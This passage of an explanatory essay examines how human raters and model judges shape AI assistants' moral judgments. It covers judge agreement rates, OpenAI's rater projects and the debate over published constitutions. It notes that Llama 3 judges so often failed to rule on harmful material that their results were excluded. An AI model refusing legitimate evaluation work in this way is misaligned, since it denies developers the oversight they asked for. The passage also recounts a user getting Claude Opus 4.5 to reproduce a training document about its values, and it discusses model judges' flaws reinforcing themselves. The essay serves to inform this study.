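The three kinds of harm in the judge model's prompt closely follow Anthropic's 2021 notes on harmlessness. In this respect the model has more guidance than the raters had. But it still has to decide what is offensive and how much care is enough, and the prompt does not settle whether a parent may read a daughter's messages.

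He and colleagues also checked how often different judges agreed with the original human labels on harmlessness. They either had the judge score each answer separately from 1 to 10 and compared the scores, or had it choose between the two answers directly:

| Judge | Agreement when scoring | Agreement when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | 79.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.4% | 68.9% |
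| Qwen2 72B | 73.9% | 67.2% |

For the two most capable judges, the format of the question changed agreement by more than 20 percentage points. Like human raters, models can give quite different moral judgments depending on how a developer asks. The figures also count the raters' labels as correct, although Anthropic's own researchers had often disagreed with them, so a judge that matched every label would have reproduced the raters' mistakes.

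A model's safety training can also interfere with its judgments. Llama 3 models failed to give a valid judgment on harmful material so often that the researchers excluded the models' results. Mu and colleagues had avoided this kind of problem by using a grader trained only to be helpful, which was also more precise at recognizing prohibited content.

### What OpenAI's raters do now

The most detailed recent account of raters' work comes from leaked documents. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the news site 404 Media, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. A rater reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several answers. One of the guides defines an excellent answer as one that understands the user's intent, gives accurate help, and is "clear, natural and appropriately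 warm". The raters also train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

Raters are also told to escalate tasks with "potential safety concerns" or personal information, so a request for bomb-making instructions would probably leave the ordinary queue. Their job is very different from Anthropic's red teaming in 2022.

But the project still involves moral judgment. Suppose the worried parent writes that any good mother would read her daughter's phone, and asks ChatGPT to agree. A rater who doesn't see a safety concern has to decide whether an answer that agrees is warm or just flattering. The rater may also see a summary of the parent's past use of ChatGPT, which could affect the decision. OpenAI removes usernames and filters out personal details, but acknowledges that the filter misses some, so a rater judging whether ChatGPT respected the daughter's privacy could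 see private details about her.

The number of contractors is a poor guide to how much raters shape an assistant's morals, because many contractors may never judge harm. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand of them, according to an internal document that Cox described in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reported that 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers on Project Stagecraft wrote realistic work assignments in their own professions, such as a nurse specialist's request for a ten-page review of medical research.

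Other companies also still use people. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the Guardian's account of a rater who worked on three generations of Google's Gemini. Her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words.

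Some raters now have a model do the judging for them. OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI in their work, and two of them told Cox that people had lost their jobs for doing so. Another shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Contractors who check other people's work look for signs such as repetitive wording, too many dashes and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or to tell a rater why they suspect AI.

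When a rater secretly uses a chatbot, the developer pays for a human judgment but gets a model's. The developer doesn't know which model the rater used or what the rater asked it, so the judgment is harder to inspect than one from an official model judge with a written prompt.

A contractor who had worked for various AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. For example, if 80% of honest raters prefer answer B and 5% of all raters deliberately choose the answer they think is worse, the share choosing B falls only to 77% (0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20%). Such raters would have a larger effect if they were among a few people who produced most of the data, as in Anthropic's early project.

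### Whether written rules open the morals to inspection

Supporters of written rules argue that the rules let people see what an assistant is supposed to value. Even when a company publishes tens of thousands of comparisons, Bai and colleagues wrote, "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact" of so much information. By contrast, anyone can read 16 principles and object to one of them. A model judge is also easier to test and revise than a crowd of raters, because a developer can change one sentence in its prompt, run it again on the same answers, and see which judgments change.

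Anthropic's constitution supports this argument, but its history shows that a written rule can still be secret. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how, in late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of a long document about its values. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and published the full constitution in January 2026. So people had been talking to a model trained on rules they couldn't look up. OpenAI's o-series models reason about internal policies that include some distinctions missing from the public Model Spec. Mu and colleagues released their grader's prompts, but for a simplified example policy.

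Publishing the rules also doesn't settle who should write them. Mu and colleagues assumed that the "relevant stakeholders" had already agreed on a policy, and Bai and colleagues thought a larger group should rewrite their principles.

Critics reply that the rules show only part of what an assistant learns, because models now make the judgment calls that raters used to make. The experiments at Anthropic support them. The researchers prompted Claude to follow the constitution when it first answered the users' dilemmas, but training on those answers barely helped. Training produced a large improvement only after Claude had reread its answers beside the relevant passage and rewritten them. Someone who had read only the constitution could not have predicted this difference. Bai and colleagues themselves warned that automating supervision could obscure how a developer makes decisions, though they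 hoped that having models write out their reasoning would help.

Some critics add that the judge's own sense of harm came partly from earlier raters. This is more accurate for some systems than for others:

- In *Constitutional AI*, the basic judge had only been through pretraining, so no rater had shaped it. The judge that reasoned step by step had learned from raters' helpfulness comparisons.
- OpenAI's grader for rule-based rewards had learned from demonstrations of helpful conversations.
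- Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote and revised the advice for *Teaching Claude Why*, had gone through training that relied mostly on RLHF data.

Where raters did shape the judge model, much of their documented influence came through judgments of helpfulness, and it is unclear how much this affected the model's judgments of harm. A developer could find out by training two judges from the same base model, one with raters' comparisons and one without, and having both apply the same constitution to the same pairs of answers. The pairs on which they disagreed would show what the raters had added beyond the constitution.

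A model's mistakes may also reinforce themselves. *On Deliberative Alignment* argues that when a model judges its own outputs during training, any flaw in its starting point will "crystalize and expand", although it notes that OpenAI checks the results against human feedback afterwards. The stock phrases in Anthropic's overtrained assistants are a mild example of a flaw that training made worse. A model judge that applied privacy rules only to adults would approve answer A every time, whereas a group of raters would probably include some who disagreed. A small set of carefully labeled answers could reveal this mistake, but only if it included a case involving a teenager.

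Outsiders can't tell which of these concerns matters most for a current assistant, because companies publish so little about the mix of human and model judgments they use. In a document accompanying the June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" that includes public and private datasets and synthetic data. That description doesn't separate raters' labels from a model's. For each new assistant, a company could report how many judgments of harm came from raters, from its own staff and from models, and publish the instructions each received.
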